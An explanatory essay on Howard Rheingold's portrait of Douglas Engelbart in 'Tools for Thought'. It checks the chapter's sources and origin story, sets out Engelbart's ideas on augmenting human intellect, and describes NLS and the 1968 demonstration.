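# Howard Rheingold's portrait of Douglas Engelbart and the augmentation of human intellect

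## Rheingold's book and how he came to write about Engelbart

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American electrical engineer who spent most of his working life trying to use computers to make people better at understanding and solving complicated problems, which he called augmenting human intellect. He is best known for the mouse, which his laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute developed in the 1960s, but it was only a small part of what he had in mind. In 1968 he and his staff showed a San Francisco audience a working system with on-screen editing, links between documents, and a display that people in different places could share.

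Howard Rheingold devoted the ninth of the fourteen chapters in *Tools for Thought* (1985) to Engelbart and called it "The Loneliness of a Long-Distance Thinker". Rheingold, who was not an engineer, told Dawson (2023), in *Howard Rheingold on human cooperation*, that he had wanted to study consciousness, gave up after a year of graduate school, and went on to write in San Francisco with a typewriter, a library card and a telephone. He first became interested in computers when he heard a rumour that you could write on a screen and never have to retype a page. He later wrote *The Virtual Community* (1993) and *Smart Mobs* (2002), about what people do together over networks.

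### A history of outsiders

Rheingold calls a computer that extends thinking and communication a mind amplifier. He argues that this use of the computer came from a handful of people at odds with their own field, not from the computer industry, academic computer science or hobbyists. By his count, at most five people in 1950 doubted that computers were just for calculation. He ruled out the hobbyists in response to journalists of the early 1980s, who were writing about Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and teenagers in garages. Rheingold thought they had started the story about twenty years too late.

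Rheingold sorts the people he profiles into generations. The "patriarchs" run from Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace to Alan Turing, John von Neumann and Claude Shannon. The "pioneers" are J. C. R. Licklider, Engelbart, Bob Taylor and Alan Kay. After them come younger "infonauts" such as Ted Nelson, who was trying to build a world library of linked texts.

The pioneers were "outsiders" to the computer industry, but they depended largely on military money. Von Neumann, in Rheingold's own telling, died with the Joint Chiefs of Staff around his bed. Rheingold has never hidden the military's role. He told Dawson that personal computing came from a meeting of the war machine, the universities and some wild thinkers, none of whom would have managed it alone.

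Several people and institutions recur in Engelbart's story. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had built analogue computers at MIT, directed American scientific research during the Second World War. In July 1945 he published "As We May Think", an essay proposing the memex, an imaginary machine that would store what a person had read and find it again quickly. Licklider, a psychologist at MIT, argued in 1960 for a close working partnership between people and computers. Late in 1962 he took over computing research at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which became Engelbart's main funder. Taylor, also a psychologist, arranged funding for Engelbart while at NASA and later ran the ARPA office. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in Menlo Park, California, employed Engelbart from 1957 to 1977. Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre in nearby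 Palo Alto, hired some of Engelbart's best people in the early 1970s and built the Alto, which Rheingold calls the first true personal computer.

### Meeting Engelbart

A reader's overview from 2021, also titled *Tools for Thought*, says the book shifts around chapter nine from the historical record to people who were still active when Rheingold wrote it. The shift is a little more gradual, since Licklider, whom Rheingold covers earlier, was also alive and at MIT. But the method plainly changes with Engelbart, because Rheingold could sit across a desk from him, watch his face and ask him what he remembered.

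Rheingold also researched the book in a different order from its chapters. In a summary for a later edition of *Tools For Thought*, Rheingold (1995) recalled that the project began when he discovered Xerox PARC and Engelbart. He went back to research Babbage, Boole, Turing and von Neumann only after that. So he studied the patriarchs as predecessors of people he had already met, and Engelbart is close to being the reason the book exists.

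Rheingold met Engelbart through his work at PARC. He told Dawson that he had telephoned the centre every Friday to ask for freelance writing work until it gave him some. One assignment was to wander the building and find interesting people to talk to. Taylor introduced him to Engelbart, Rheingold recalled in an essay for *The Engelbart Hypothesis* (Landau and Clegg, 2009), a book of conversations with Engelbart and tributes from his colleagues. Engelbart was by then at Tymshare, the computer company that had bought his system from SRI, and Rheingold found him in the early 1980s in "this little warren in the corner of an office". Rheingold compares him to John the Baptist and to Coleridge's Ancient Mariner, who holds a stranger still until he has told his tale, and writes that he "became a convert to his vision".

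A biographical note in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, which introduces a conference history that Engelbart wrote in the mid-1980s, lists him at Tymshare from January 1977 to March 1984. By the time Rheingold's book came out, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had bought Tymshare, and Engelbart worked for the new owner. The chapter still places him at Tymshare, so some of its present-tense description was already out of date when it was published.

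Rheingold returned to Engelbart in the 2000 edition of the book, which includes interviews from 1999, and again in the 2009 essay, a 2013 article for *Technology Review*, and the 2023 interview.

### What the chapter rests on

Although Rheingold writes as a convert, his chapter includes criticism of Engelbart. He calls him "a less-than-ideal manager of projects and people", reports that even friends found him stubborn, and says colleagues thought he had stayed loyal to an obsolescent idea. The chapter's sources are a bigger problem than Rheingold's enthusiasm.

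The chapter has twelve notes. Eight cite papers that Engelbart wrote or co-wrote, and five of those cite a single 1963 article. The other four cite Bush's essay, two books by the management writer Peter Drucker, and a 1971 magazine profile by Nilo Lindgren, whom Rheingold describes as Engelbart's friend. The long quotations from the papers are the most reliable part of the chapter, because anyone can check them against the originals. The life story is harder to verify because it consists mostly of what Engelbart told Rheingold in the early 1980s, more than three decades after the earliest events. Engelbart is the only witness for several of the best scenes, such as a call from a roadside phone booth and a colleague's warning to keep his ideas to himself.

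Rheingold draws on few other people. Alan Kay, who worked at PARC, contributes a joke about Moses. James Fadiman, a psychologist who joined the laboratory to observe it, provides some findings on how people resist new tools, and unnamed members of the 1968 audience recall the day. Rheingold quotes nobody from SRI's management, and he apparently imagined their reaction when ARPA offered Engelbart large sums. He writes that "one can imagine" the managers pulling out the organisation chart to find out who this man was.

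The chapter is excellent evidence of how Engelbart, in the early 1980s, understood his own life. It is thin evidence of what his employers thought of him. Its account of what he was thinking in 1945 needs checking against what he said at other times, and enough of that survives to make the check worthwhile.

### Leyte, 1945, and the road to work, 1950

Rheingold tells the origin of the idea in two scenes. The first is set in the Philippines at the end of the summer of 1945. Engelbart, a twenty-year-old navy radar technician waiting for his ship home, finds Bush's essay in a Red Cross library built on stilts. Rheingold writes that this is where Engelbart "first encountered the dream that has dominated most of his life". With the news of Hiroshima still fresh, Engelbart wonders whether the inventiveness behind the bomb might help prevent such destruction in future.

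The second scene is set in December 1950. Engelbart was 25 and an electrical engineer at Ames Laboratory in California, part of the government body that later became NASA. Driving to work on the Monday after he got engaged, he realised he had run out of goals. As a child of the Depression he had wanted an education, a steady job and a marriage, and he now had or nearly had all three. He worked out that he had about five and a half million working minutes left, and spent the next few months deciding what to do with them.

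Engelbart gave a fuller version of his reasoning to the historians Lowood and Adams (1986) in *Douglas Engelbart*. He wanted to do as much good as he could, so he considered the causes he might join. Every crusade needed money, recruits and good management, would probably fail, and might do unforeseen harm if it succeeded. He had read, for example, of campaigners who beat malaria in a region, only for the population to outgrow the land and starve. He also thought that problems were becoming more complex while the time for solving them got shorter. He multiplied complexity by urgency to measure how hard mankind's problems were, and decided that their difficulty had outgrown people's ability to cope. Improving that ability would help every other cause at once.

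Engelbart then pictured himself at a large cathode-ray screen covered in symbols, controlling them with knobs and levers, while colleagues in other rooms sat at screens connected to the same computer. He told Lowood and Adams that his radar training was critical to this idea. He had serviced sets whose circuits turned signals into shapes on a screen and whose operators moved markers with a crank, so he knew the engineering was possible. He did not yet know how a computer worked, and at Ames the word "computer" referred to an underpaid woman with a hand calculator.

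Engelbart's accounts of this second scene differ only in minor details. The picture took half an hour to arrive in one version and about an hour in another. He told Landau and Clegg that it happened in the early spring of 1950, which must be a mistake for 1951, since the engagement came first. All of these versions come from Engelbart himself, so they don't independently confirm one another. Still, he had already dated his goal to 1951 in a letter of 1962, long before he had a reputation to protect.

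### Did the dream begin with Bush?

The first scene is less accurate. Engelbart was waiting for a posting, not on his way home, when he found the library on the island of Leyte. He told Lowood and Adams that his ship left San Francisco on the day of the Japanese surrender. The men on deck shouted for it to turn round, but it carried on into the fog and landed them in the Philippines thirty-eight days later. He stayed there for most of a year. John Naughton, in *Engelbart pages* (2013), also writes that Engelbart was waiting for a ship home, directly above a quotation in which he describes waiting for an assignment.

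That is a small error. How Bush's essay affected Engelbart matters more. Rheingold describes him as "infected" by the idea in 1945 and incubating it for five years. But Engelbart told Landau and Clegg that although the essay had intrigued him, his goal "didn't surface until quite a bit later". He saw how Bush's concepts fitted his plans only after he had committed himself to augmenting people.

The earliest testimony is Engelbart's letter to Bush of 24 May 1962 (Engelbart, 1962, *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*). He recalls reading the essay "avidly" on Leyte, says that he formed his goal in 1951, and says that he "re-discovered" the essay about three years earlier, around 1959. He was startled to find how closely his aims had followed Bush's, and he thought the essay had "probably" influenced him. Some of that warmth may be courtesy, since he was asking permission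 to quote at length, but his surprise suggests that he had not been consciously following the essay all along.

His choices after the war are even better evidence, because they do not depend on how he later felt about Bush. Back at college in Oregon he chose the electric power option over electronics, and he told Lowood and Adams that he doubted he would have done so with "some great vector in mind". In his final year he gave a seminar talk on one of the early computers and felt no calling. He described himself in 1945 as a "naive drifter". He also said clearly that the essay had thrilled him, that he told people about it and that he never forgot it. He does not mention Hiroshima in the letter to Bush or in his account of the library to Lowood and Adams.

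In the conference history that Irby introduced, Engelbart begins with the radar screens in early 1951 and leaves Bush out of the origin of his work. Asked about Bush's essay in 2000, he told Invisible Revolution about his thinking in 1960 and 1961, fifteen years after he had read it (*The Atlantic Monthly Article*). *The MIT/Brown Vannevar Bush Symposium*, from the Doug Engelbart Institute, also dates the essay's appearance in his work to about 1959 or 1960.

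Engelbart himself makes the connection to Bush in Rheingold's chapter. Describing the sketches he made after the 1950 drive, he speaks of "a system like the one Vannevar Bush had suggested". By the early 1980s he had known for twenty years how well his ideas fitted Bush's, and he may have merged them when he told the story. Bush may also have influenced him without his knowing it, as Engelbart allowed in 1962, but no document could settle that. It is more likely that he reached his goal through worry about complexity and a knowledge of radar, and then found in Bush a predecessor whose examples he could use.

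The correction barely affects Rheingold's larger argument, because Engelbart still came to the idea without any help from the computer industry. It does weaken the book's image of a "continuous chain of thought", with one mind passing the idea to the next, since in this case two engineers seem to have reached much the same idea separately.

Still, the tidier version has persisted. The Computer History Museum says Engelbart pictured a digital form of the system he had read about and made it his life's work. The scholarly profile *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* credits the essay with inspiring his career, but its reference list includes an Engelbart quotation from Rheingold's book, so its agreement with Rheingold may not be independent. In July 2022 Engelbart's daughter Christina came across the story again in a popular profile and marked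 it as a "common myth" using the annotation service Hypothesis.

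## What "augmenting human intellect" means

Engelbart wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) at SRI for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The report set out the goal he had chosen eleven years earlier. He defined augmenting people's intellect as increasing their ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes, and solve it. They might work faster or better, or get some grasp of a problem that used to be beyond them. He had professionals in mind, such as diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers. He wanted a whole way of working that combined hunches and trial and error with formal methods and electronic equipment, rather than "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations".

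Engelbart's first example is an architect designing a building on a steep hillside. The architect works at a screen about three feet across and enters specifications for the excavation, floor slab and walls. A computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", redraws the scene after each entry. It calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect's working lists grow into a linked record of the thinking behind the design, which a builder or client can later explore and annotate. Engelbart stressed that much of this work isn't mathematical. He thought anyone who reasons with symbols, including ordinary words, could benefit.

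Rheingold's chapter names and quotes Engelbart (1963), *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, which is shorter than the 1962 report. In an endnote, Engelbart thanks Rowena Swanson, of the same Air Force office, who extracted the material from the report and organised it. Readers of the chapter therefore see Engelbart's ideas as Swanson selected them, although Rheingold told Dawson that reading the 1962 report had completely changed his idea of what he could do. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* lists both texts, along with a 1961 summary proposal, as products of one study.

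### A person and what they have learned to use

Engelbart wanted to improve a system he called H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Language means the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols that stand for them, so it includes charts and numerals as well as languages such as English. Artifacts are physical objects, including the pencils and computers with which people handle symbols. Methodology is the procedures and strategies a person uses to reach a goal. Training is the practice that makes the other three usable.

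On this view, ability belongs to the combination. Engelbart pointed out that Arabic numerals generally work better than Roman ones for numerical material, an advantage that does not come from the reader's brain. He also imagined an "aborigine" who had the same inborn abilities as a city-dweller but could not drive through traffic or request a library book, though he could learn to drive step by step. Rheingold (1985) moves this person to the New Guinea highlands and adds the reverse case of a New Yorker who does not know how to build a grass shelter. This is a good addition because Engelbart's version alone can read like a ranking of cultures.

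Training is the least developed part of the scheme. Sitaker (2018) noted in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"* that Engelbart never explains who would provide it. Employers might train their staff, people might train themselves, or a government might require training for everyone.

### The memo and the writing machine

Engelbart pictured everything a person can do as a hierarchy of skills built from simpler skills. His main example, which Rheingold reuses, was writing a memo. In Rheingold's version, the top of the hierarchy holds the memo's purpose, its intended audience and the writer's role in the organisation. The middle consists of gathering facts, asking for opinions, weighing alternatives and putting the result into words. The bottom holds the typewriter, pencil, paper and office mail.

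Engelbart divided the job of writing a memo differently, into planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the copy and distributing it. He then added an "executive" ability to call on these in the right order (he called it the seventh, though he had listed only five). The memo is also one step in something larger, such as organising a committee or changing a policy. A writer can plan and compose a short memo mentally, but may need pencil and paper even to plan a complicated one. Tools can therefore help at any level, and Engelbart expected computers to help with planning and supervision as well as typing. Rheingold's ladder is easier to picture, but it puts the machine at the lowest level.

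Engelbart then asked his readers to imagine a new writing machine, a fast electric typewriter that adds an invisible code to each character it prints. The writer sweeps a pencil-like stylus along a line of old text, and the machine types the line again in the new draft. Rheingold says this is what we now call a word processor. The process is an early form of copying and pasting, but the machine has no screen and the text stays on paper.

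At first the writer saves some retyping. But if a new draft takes little effort, the writer can put down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards. More complicated lines of thought become manageable because they are easier to untangle. It may then be worth keeping special files of notes for use in current work, and those files make more elaborate procedures possible. Engelbart thought a new high-level skill could also bring about change at lower levels, by giving people a use for some simpler ability they had not been using.

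Engelbart complained that most people imagined only a single round of improvement. He expected a loop in which better ways of handling symbols improve people's thinking, which then helps them devise even better ways.

Engelbart had tried something close to this at his own desk, though neither the 1963 article nor Rheingold's chapter mentions it. For eight years he had kept notes on cards with notched edges, which he sorted with a needle. When he used them to plan a memo about a research project, the cards soon fell into three groups, covering the memo's aims, organisation and content, and each group had similar divisions inside it. Copying and editing statements by hand was tedious, and when he changed one, he could not always remember why he had written it that way. He wished for a device that would copy words from card to card, and for links between cards, each of which he reckoned would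 take about three seconds to make. The imaginary writing machine looks like an answer to at least the tedium of copying and editing by hand.

### Four ways of handling symbols

Engelbart also placed the computer in the last of four stages of human thinking. In the first, concept manipulation, people think without words. For example, someone who has let a door swing shut suddenly pictures a person behind them carrying hot coffee and sticky pastries, and throws out an arm to stop the door. The second stage is symbol manipulation in the head. A shepherd who can count has to remember only the number twenty-seven, rather than what each sheep looks like. In the third, manual external symbol manipulation, people move some of the work outside their heads by drawing in sand or writing on paper. In the fourth, automated external symbol manipulation, a computer stores, rearranges and redraws the symbols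 almost as soon as the person asks.

Rheingold gets the middle two stages wrong by basing the second on speech and writing and the third on printing. Engelbart explicitly excluded communication through speech and writing when he described the second stage. He introduced writing in the third, only as an aid to the writer's own thinking. Engelbart doesn't mention printing in this sequence.

This changes the meaning. Rheingold's version is a familiar history of communication, in which the computer follows the printing press. Engelbart was describing an individual working on a problem, for whom a pencil matters more than a press because it lets them put down and change their own symbols. He was also less sure about the history than Rheingold makes him sound. He called the sequence a "historical progression" in the 1962 report, but "not necessarily historical" in the 1963 article, which Rheingold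 was using.

### The argument and its evidence

Engelbart's case for building such a system comes down to a few steps:

1. What people can understand and solve depends on a whole system of person, language, tools, methods and training.
2. People can redesign that system deliberately.
3. A small change to a basic skill can spread upward and alter the skills that depend on it.
4. Computers can greatly change one basic skill, the handling of symbols, and so can raise people's ability to solve problems.

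The best supported of these claims is that intellectual work depends on a whole system. The sheep, the numerals and the memo are everyday examples, and it is hard to think of a serious intellectual job that people do without borrowed words, tools or methods. Engelbart offered the deliberate redesign of that system as a hypothesis, and he wanted researchers to test it and measure "the gains if any".

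Engelbart connected the spread of small changes to an idea from the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that the structure of a language limits how its speakers see the world. He added a "Neo-Whorfian" hypothesis that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their ability to think. He assumed this only "for the sake of discussion".

Engelbart did run one small test, in which he tied a pencil to a brick and compared the results with ordinary handwriting and typing. He made the tool worse because that was easier than making it better. Writing with the brick was slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. Writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm. He then imagined a civilisation that had only pencils like this. Its people would probably keep the records of commerce and government in a very different form, so their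 society would develop differently. The effort of calculating and writing out careful arguments would also discourage many of them from trying out new ideas.

The experiment shows only that a clumsy pencil makes for clumsy writing. The effects on civilisation are conjecture, and Engelbart claimed only slight intuitive support for his hypothesis. Even if a bad pencil holds people back, a superb one may not help them to the same degree, because their knowledge or judgement may then be the limit. Engelbart thought intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's effectiveness, but he gave no measurements to support this.

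The most vivid part of the report is a fictional demonstration, in which a "friendly fellow" named Joe shows the reader a future system with two nearly horizontal screens, a set of keys for each hand, and light pens for pointing at the text. Joe can enter about 180 words a minute by pressing several keys at once, and he can delete or move a passage almost instantly. He can also call up a dictionary definition with a few keystrokes. Joe says that when his group took this feature away from some of their more advanced tasks, "the result was a mess". Engelbart needed this sort of evidence, but Joe and his results are invented. The typing speed was also optimistic, since people using the real keysets managed only about 50 words a minute, according to anecdotes that Sitaker reports.

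Rheingold leaves out the architect, the brick and Joe, probably because Swanson's selection omits them too. His readers therefore miss the report's one physical test and its fullest picture of augmented work. He does include the 1963 article's imaginary pocket device, which finds any dictionary entry in under three seconds, and Engelbart's unanswered questions about how it might change vocabulary, education and organisations.

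Engelbart expected even a small change in one skill to affect the others, and generative AI has made this a practical question again. If it helped scientists come up with hypotheses faster than they could test them, the first effect would be a longer queue of untested ideas. The work as a whole would speed up only if people also redesigned the testing. Some knock-on effects are also unwelcome. For an April 2026 workshop in Barcelona, researchers in Microsoft's *Tools for Thought* project asked how to stop generative AI from eroding people's thinking as well as how to use it for augmentation.

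### Automation and artificial intelligence

Rheingold distinguishes automation, such as a machine taking over some typing, from augmentation, the wider change in how people think and work once the typing is easier. He says Engelbart chose the word "augmentation" to mark this difference. The chapter's online text mistakenly has "augmentation" where the contrasting word should be "automation".

Engelbart saw the difference, and thought people missed richer possibilities if they pictured the computer "as just helping them do the things they do now". But he treated automation as a means to augmentation, not its opposite. He called his fourth stage "automated" and wrote about "automating" the H-LAM/T system. In his view, the machine takes over a simple job, and augmentation follows if the person reorganises the work that depends on it. Rheingold similarly told Dawson that automating low-level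 tasks frees "brain space" for things you could not do before.

Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he traced to the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby, because he did not expect to make people cleverer. He later accepted it to mean that a person with good tools, language and methods shows more intelligence than the same person without them, and that the extra intelligence belongs to the combination. In that sense, he wrote, the development of "artificial intelligence" had been "going on for centuries".

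Engelbart argued that research on augmentation could start before anyone knew how to make computers more "intelligent" or how the human mind worked. He still included artificial intelligence among the disciplines his researchers should draw on in the 1962 report, and he expected its programming techniques to be valuable. Joe's computer, also called the Clerk, checks arguments for inconsistencies. When Joe wants to define a new concept, it leads him through a series of questions, choosing each one according to his last answer, and then drafts the definition. Joe still considers it much less intelligent than any human helper his group would hire.

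Engelbart assumed that the key decision in solving a complex problem would come from the person's own mind, and that the main purpose of all the earlier work was to prepare that mind. A computer that only gave an answer, without helping the person understand the problem, would fit his approach badly, even if the answer were correct.

Rheingold judged language models by a similar standard in 2023. He told Dawson that Engelbart had brought up H-LAM/T practically every time they talked. Rheingold said artifacts had become millions of times more powerful since 1968, while methods and training had not kept up. He had asked ChatGPT for the main arguments about how human altruism evolved and got a correct and thorough answer in three seconds. He thought such systems might become the thinking partners that Licklider had described, especially if people could train them on their own notes. He also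 mentioned a lawyer who had got into trouble by relying on court cases that ChatGPT had made up. His larger worry, which he called an intuition, was that language models were strengthening misinformation and targeted propaganda faster than people were learning to deal with them. He said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge whether general AI might threaten human existence.

### Who gets augmented

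Augmentation might also widen inequality. If it multiplies people's abilities, those who start with more education, money or talent could gain the most, and people without access would fall further behind. The loop Engelbart hoped for would make this worse, because people who started early would use their first gains to make further ones.

Engelbart's closest reply is that everyone benefits when the people working on society's hardest problems get better at solving them. He also proposed a general-purpose system that people in almost any field could adapt to their work, and he hoped future systems would fit individual abilities better than existing tools did. None of this settles who would get the tools and training, or what would happen to everyone else. He expected "competitively minded individuals" to create the market for more radical equipment, which suggests that some people would adopt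 it to get ahead of others.

In 1985, Rheingold wrote that the idea of a "knowledge elite" trained in difficult computer languages had gone out of fashion as simpler personal computers spread. By 2023 he was less confident that simpler machines had solved the problem of an elite. Discussing new note-taking tools with Dawson, he said he was afraid they would not help the entire human race. He expected them to help people who were already fairly well educated and willing to take the time to train themselves.

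## Bootstrapping, NLS and the 1968 demonstration

Engelbart set out to augment his own staff first. He called this strategy bootstrapping, in which a group repeatedly builds tools that improve its own work and uses them to build better ones. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) described the laboratory's researchers as both experimenters and subjects. They wanted to do all of their work at the screen, from plans and programs to memos and rough notes. Bill English, the paper's co-author and the laboratory's chief engineer, recalled in a note to Landau and Clegg's book that the laboratory took the name Augmentation Research Center (ARC) only in early 1970.

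A team that uses the tools it builds soon finds out when one is bad. But serving as their own test group also shaped what the team built. Engelbart and English expected the system to suit people who develop complicated computer systems, which they considered a bonus, and hoped other professions could adopt all or parts of it. Still, success in the laboratory would be weak evidence that the system could help the diplomats and lawyers Engelbart had also had in mind in 1962.

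### Building the tools with the tools

Rheingold divides the plan into three stages. The first was a text editor that non-programmers could use to write, store and rearrange their work. In the second, the staff used the editor to describe the system and design its successor. The third was a full set of tools for intellectual work, along with procedures for using them alone and in groups. He says ARC had completed the first two stages by 1968.

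In *Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques*, Engelbart (1969) reported to NASA on the second stage. From December 1966 the staff had to write specifications for a new computer, and for about six months nearly everyone did this with the text systems on the old one. The old machine had a single screen, which twelve people shared for about twenty hours a week. The rest of the time they used an off-line system, writing out changes for the computer to make later. Writing changes without an up-to-date printout was risky, so they often had to print a file after every session at the screen.

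The bootstrapping partly broke down in 1967, when the programmers began writing software for the new computer, including the next version of ARC's editor. For a while they worked at Teletypes, which were typewriter-like terminals, and used the manufacturer's editor. Engelbart thought ARC's editor was better, but it ran on the old machine, and moving files back and forth would have taken too much time and money.

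ARC changed computers again after 1968, and this move went better. Engelbart described it in *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, the conference history that Irby introduced. The programmers wrote the new code in the existing system, sent it over the ARPANET, ARPA's new computer network, to a machine at the University of Utah, and tested it there from the same workstations. Although the connection often failed, Engelbart thought the job took a remarkably short time, and he credited this partly to the network and partly to ARC's own software.

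### Working in NLS

That software was NLS, the oN-Line System. By late 1968 it served twelve screens from a time-sharing computer, which switches between users so quickly that each seems to have the machine to themselves. Rheingold describes a dozen people sitting together in a space like an amphitheatre, but Engelbart and English wrote that ten of the twelve screens were normally in staff offices, so Rheingold may have been describing a later layout.

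Large computer displays were very expensive, so ARC put small five-inch tubes in the computer room, pointed a television camera at each, and sent the picture to an ordinary monitor on the user's desk. A switch changed the picture to black letters on a white background, which users preferred.

A keyboard, a mouse and a five-key handset sat in front of the monitor. The mouse had two wheels underneath, one for each direction of movement, and three buttons on top. ARC chose the mouse after timing people as they selected text with several devices, including the time they lost to errors. One rejected device was operated with the knee, and Engelbart also built one that followed head movements, but both gave people cramp.

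Users typed each letter on the five-key handset by pressing one or more keys at once, like playing a chord on a piano. The keys stood for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and their sum gave the letter's place in the alphabet. The first key alone gave A, the second gave B, and the two together gave C. Five keys allowed 31 combinations, enough for the alphabet with five to spare. Typing this way was slower than using a keyboard with both hands, so people switched to the keyboard for anything longer than about ten characters. But the handset let them give commands with one hand while pointing with the mouse in the other. Engelbart and English estimated that people needed about five hours of practice before the handset was worth using.

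NLS stored text as a hierarchy of numbered "statements", each of which might be a heading, a sentence or a paragraph. Statement 3 could have parts 3A and 3B, and 3A could have parts of its own. Users could choose how many levels to display and how many lines of each statement. They could also filter a document to show, for example, only the statements in which "memory" came within four words of "allocation".

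Suppose a user wants to find a point in a long report. She asks for one level and one line, and the screen shows the first line of each main section. She points at section 3 and asks for two levels, and its subsections appear. She then points at 3E, asks for everything, and finds a list from 3E1 to 3E7. From 3E4 she can step forward to 3E5, back to 3E3, up to 3E, or down to 3E4A, the first point beneath it. If 3E4 contains the name of another statement, she can point at the name and jump to that statement. A skilled user might change the view several times in as many seconds.

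Suppose she also decides that 2B belongs after 3C. She presses the chords for M and B, meaning "move branch", while her other hand points to the text with the mouse. Everything beneath 2B moves with it. A link could refer to a statement by its number or by a name the writer had given it. Names were safer because the numbers changed when text moved.

Engelbart and English found that people almost always disliked reading text in this hierarchical form at first but later came to prefer it. Each statement could have only one set of subpoints, and Engelbart told NASA that writers often wanted two. For instance, a writer might break a complicated sentence into parts to make it clearer, and then have nowhere separate to put its supporting points.

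### The journal and shared screens

The third stage, group work, centred on the journal, a permanent, catalogued store of messages and documents. Each note or report had its own number, and later writers could link to any passage in it. Rheingold compares it to a scientific journal in which readers can jump from a citation to the cited article in seconds. He dates its development to 1965–66, but Engelbart lists the journal's first specification among the work that followed the 1968 demonstration, so the working system apparently came later, though the idea may date from 1965–66.

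Engelbart decided that the journal would record everything people sent through it. The original design had let users choose what to record, but he expected them to record too little until they learned how useful the record was. One person could never bring himself to enter a memo, because it would be there forever. Another, whom Engelbart considered very valuable, hated the idea so much that it may have hastened his departure. Nearly everyone else used the journal routinely after about a year.

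ARC had already tried sharing a screen in October 1967, at a two-day meeting with its sponsors. They met at a square table that seated twenty, with six monitors in the middle showing the same picture. One person controlled the system, while the others could pick up spare mice and move a large arrow to point things out. The speaker could call up any of about 150 project files as the discussion required. Engelbart judged the arrangement very valuable, and the following year he tried a similar one with a much larger audience.

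### The demonstration of 9 December 1968

Visitors to the laboratory had shown less interest than Engelbart expected, so he applied for a special session at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. He sat on the right of the stage at a console that the furniture company Herman Miller had made for ARC, while the audience watched a twenty-foot screen. The computer stayed in Menlo Park, about thirty miles away. A telephone line carried his keystrokes and mouse movements to it, and two leased microwave links carried the pictures back through a truck with four antennas in the hills.

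English ran the demonstration from the back of the hall. One camera was on Engelbart's face and another on his hands, and two more video signals came from Menlo Park. English chose among the four, mixed or split them, and directed the laboratory staff over an intercom. He gets a special mention in the credits in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Doug's 1968 Demo* for putting the demonstration together. The credits also list Stewart Brand, then working on his first *Whole Earth Catalog*, as a consultant and camera operator, and Engelbart's old employer, Ames, as the lender of the projector.

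Engelbart had paid for all this out of research money. As he remembered it, his contacts at ARPA and NASA in effect answered "Don't tell me!", because a failure would have got everyone into trouble.

Smithsonian magazine's *How Douglas Engelbart Invented the Future* recounts that Engelbart began by sorting a shopping list into produce, canned goods and dairy, then brought up a map of his route home. Clicking on the word "Library" opened a list with a reminder about overdue books. He showed how the mouse and handset worked together, with his hands visible in one part of the picture and the results in another. Jeff Rulifson explained the software from Menlo Park. Bill Paxton's face then appeared in a "hole" in the display, and he and Engelbart switched between each other's work and took turns controlling it.

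Rheingold reports a standing ovation for the demonstration, as do Landau and Clegg. Irby, then an engineer at another company, was in the audience and was "completely blown away". He tracked down English. SRI's personnel office had told Irby there were no openings, but the next week he sat there until English came to see him. He got a job and stayed for seven years.

Some of Rheingold's figures are too high. He writes that Engelbart held the audience for nearly two hours, but Engelbart and Irby remembered an hour and a half, and SRI International's *The inspiration behind the technology at your fingertips today* gives the same length. Rheingold puts the audience at several thousand. The Computer History Museum says over 1,000, as does Engelbart's daughter, Christina Engelbart, in *A Lifetime Pursuit*. Smithsonian magazine's *In One 1968 Presentation, This Inventor Shaped Modern Computing*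 says the auditorium had 2,000 seats, too few for the crowd Rheingold describes.

Rheingold's figure of seventeen staff in 1968 looks right, since Engelbart remembered about eighteen in 1969. Engelbart also said that about seventeen people worked on the demonstration, but he was counting outside helpers such as Brand. Rheingold's figure of thirty-five for the laboratory's later peak is too low. The peak was about forty-five in Engelbart's account, forty-seven in his daughter's and fifty in the museum's.

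### The test pilot and the video console

Rheingold calls Engelbart "the Chuck Yeager of the computer cosmos", after the test pilot who first flew faster than sound. He imagines NLS as a vehicle for travelling through information, with Engelbart calmly reporting back to an earthbound audience. English was drier in notes to Landau and Clegg's book, writing that "video conferencing, multiple windows, and networking were simulated".

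English explained that the video link ran only one way, from Menlo Park to San Francisco, so the people in the laboratory could hear Engelbart by telephone but couldn't see the stage. He said the multiple windows came from the video console at the back of the hall, not from NLS, and that the demonstration used one computer with a distant terminal rather than a network of computers. Engelbart's own history supports English about the windows, because it lists the start of their design among the work done after the demonstration.

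Yet Engelbart also said that they used no specially made system features and showed NLS as it worked at the time. The two accounts fit together if he meant the computer program and English meant the whole picture on the screen. The editing, the changing views and the jumps between statements were live. English and his crew produced the combinations of faces, hands and text with television equipment. The paper that Engelbart and English published at the same conference openly describes mixing a colleague's face with a computer display by video. One young professor accused them of a hoax, and Engelbart recalled that the team spent two days at the laboratory showing him that the system was real.

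The test-pilot comparison is fair in that Engelbart was demonstrating a new system in public. The version of NLS on the new computer was only just coming into operation when he and English wrote their paper. But the comparison suggests a man working alone, even though Rheingold does mention the dozen people working frantically behind the scenes. The event was more like a live television broadcast, with Engelbart presenting and English directing.

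### What the demonstration proved

The 1968 demonstration proved that a small team could build an interactive system for writing, organising and finding text, and could use it for their own work. The journalist John Markoff, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Dream of a Lifetime* (2005), thought the audience was dazzled because the computer had become a tool for communicating and finding information, and because all its power seemed to be at the service of one person.

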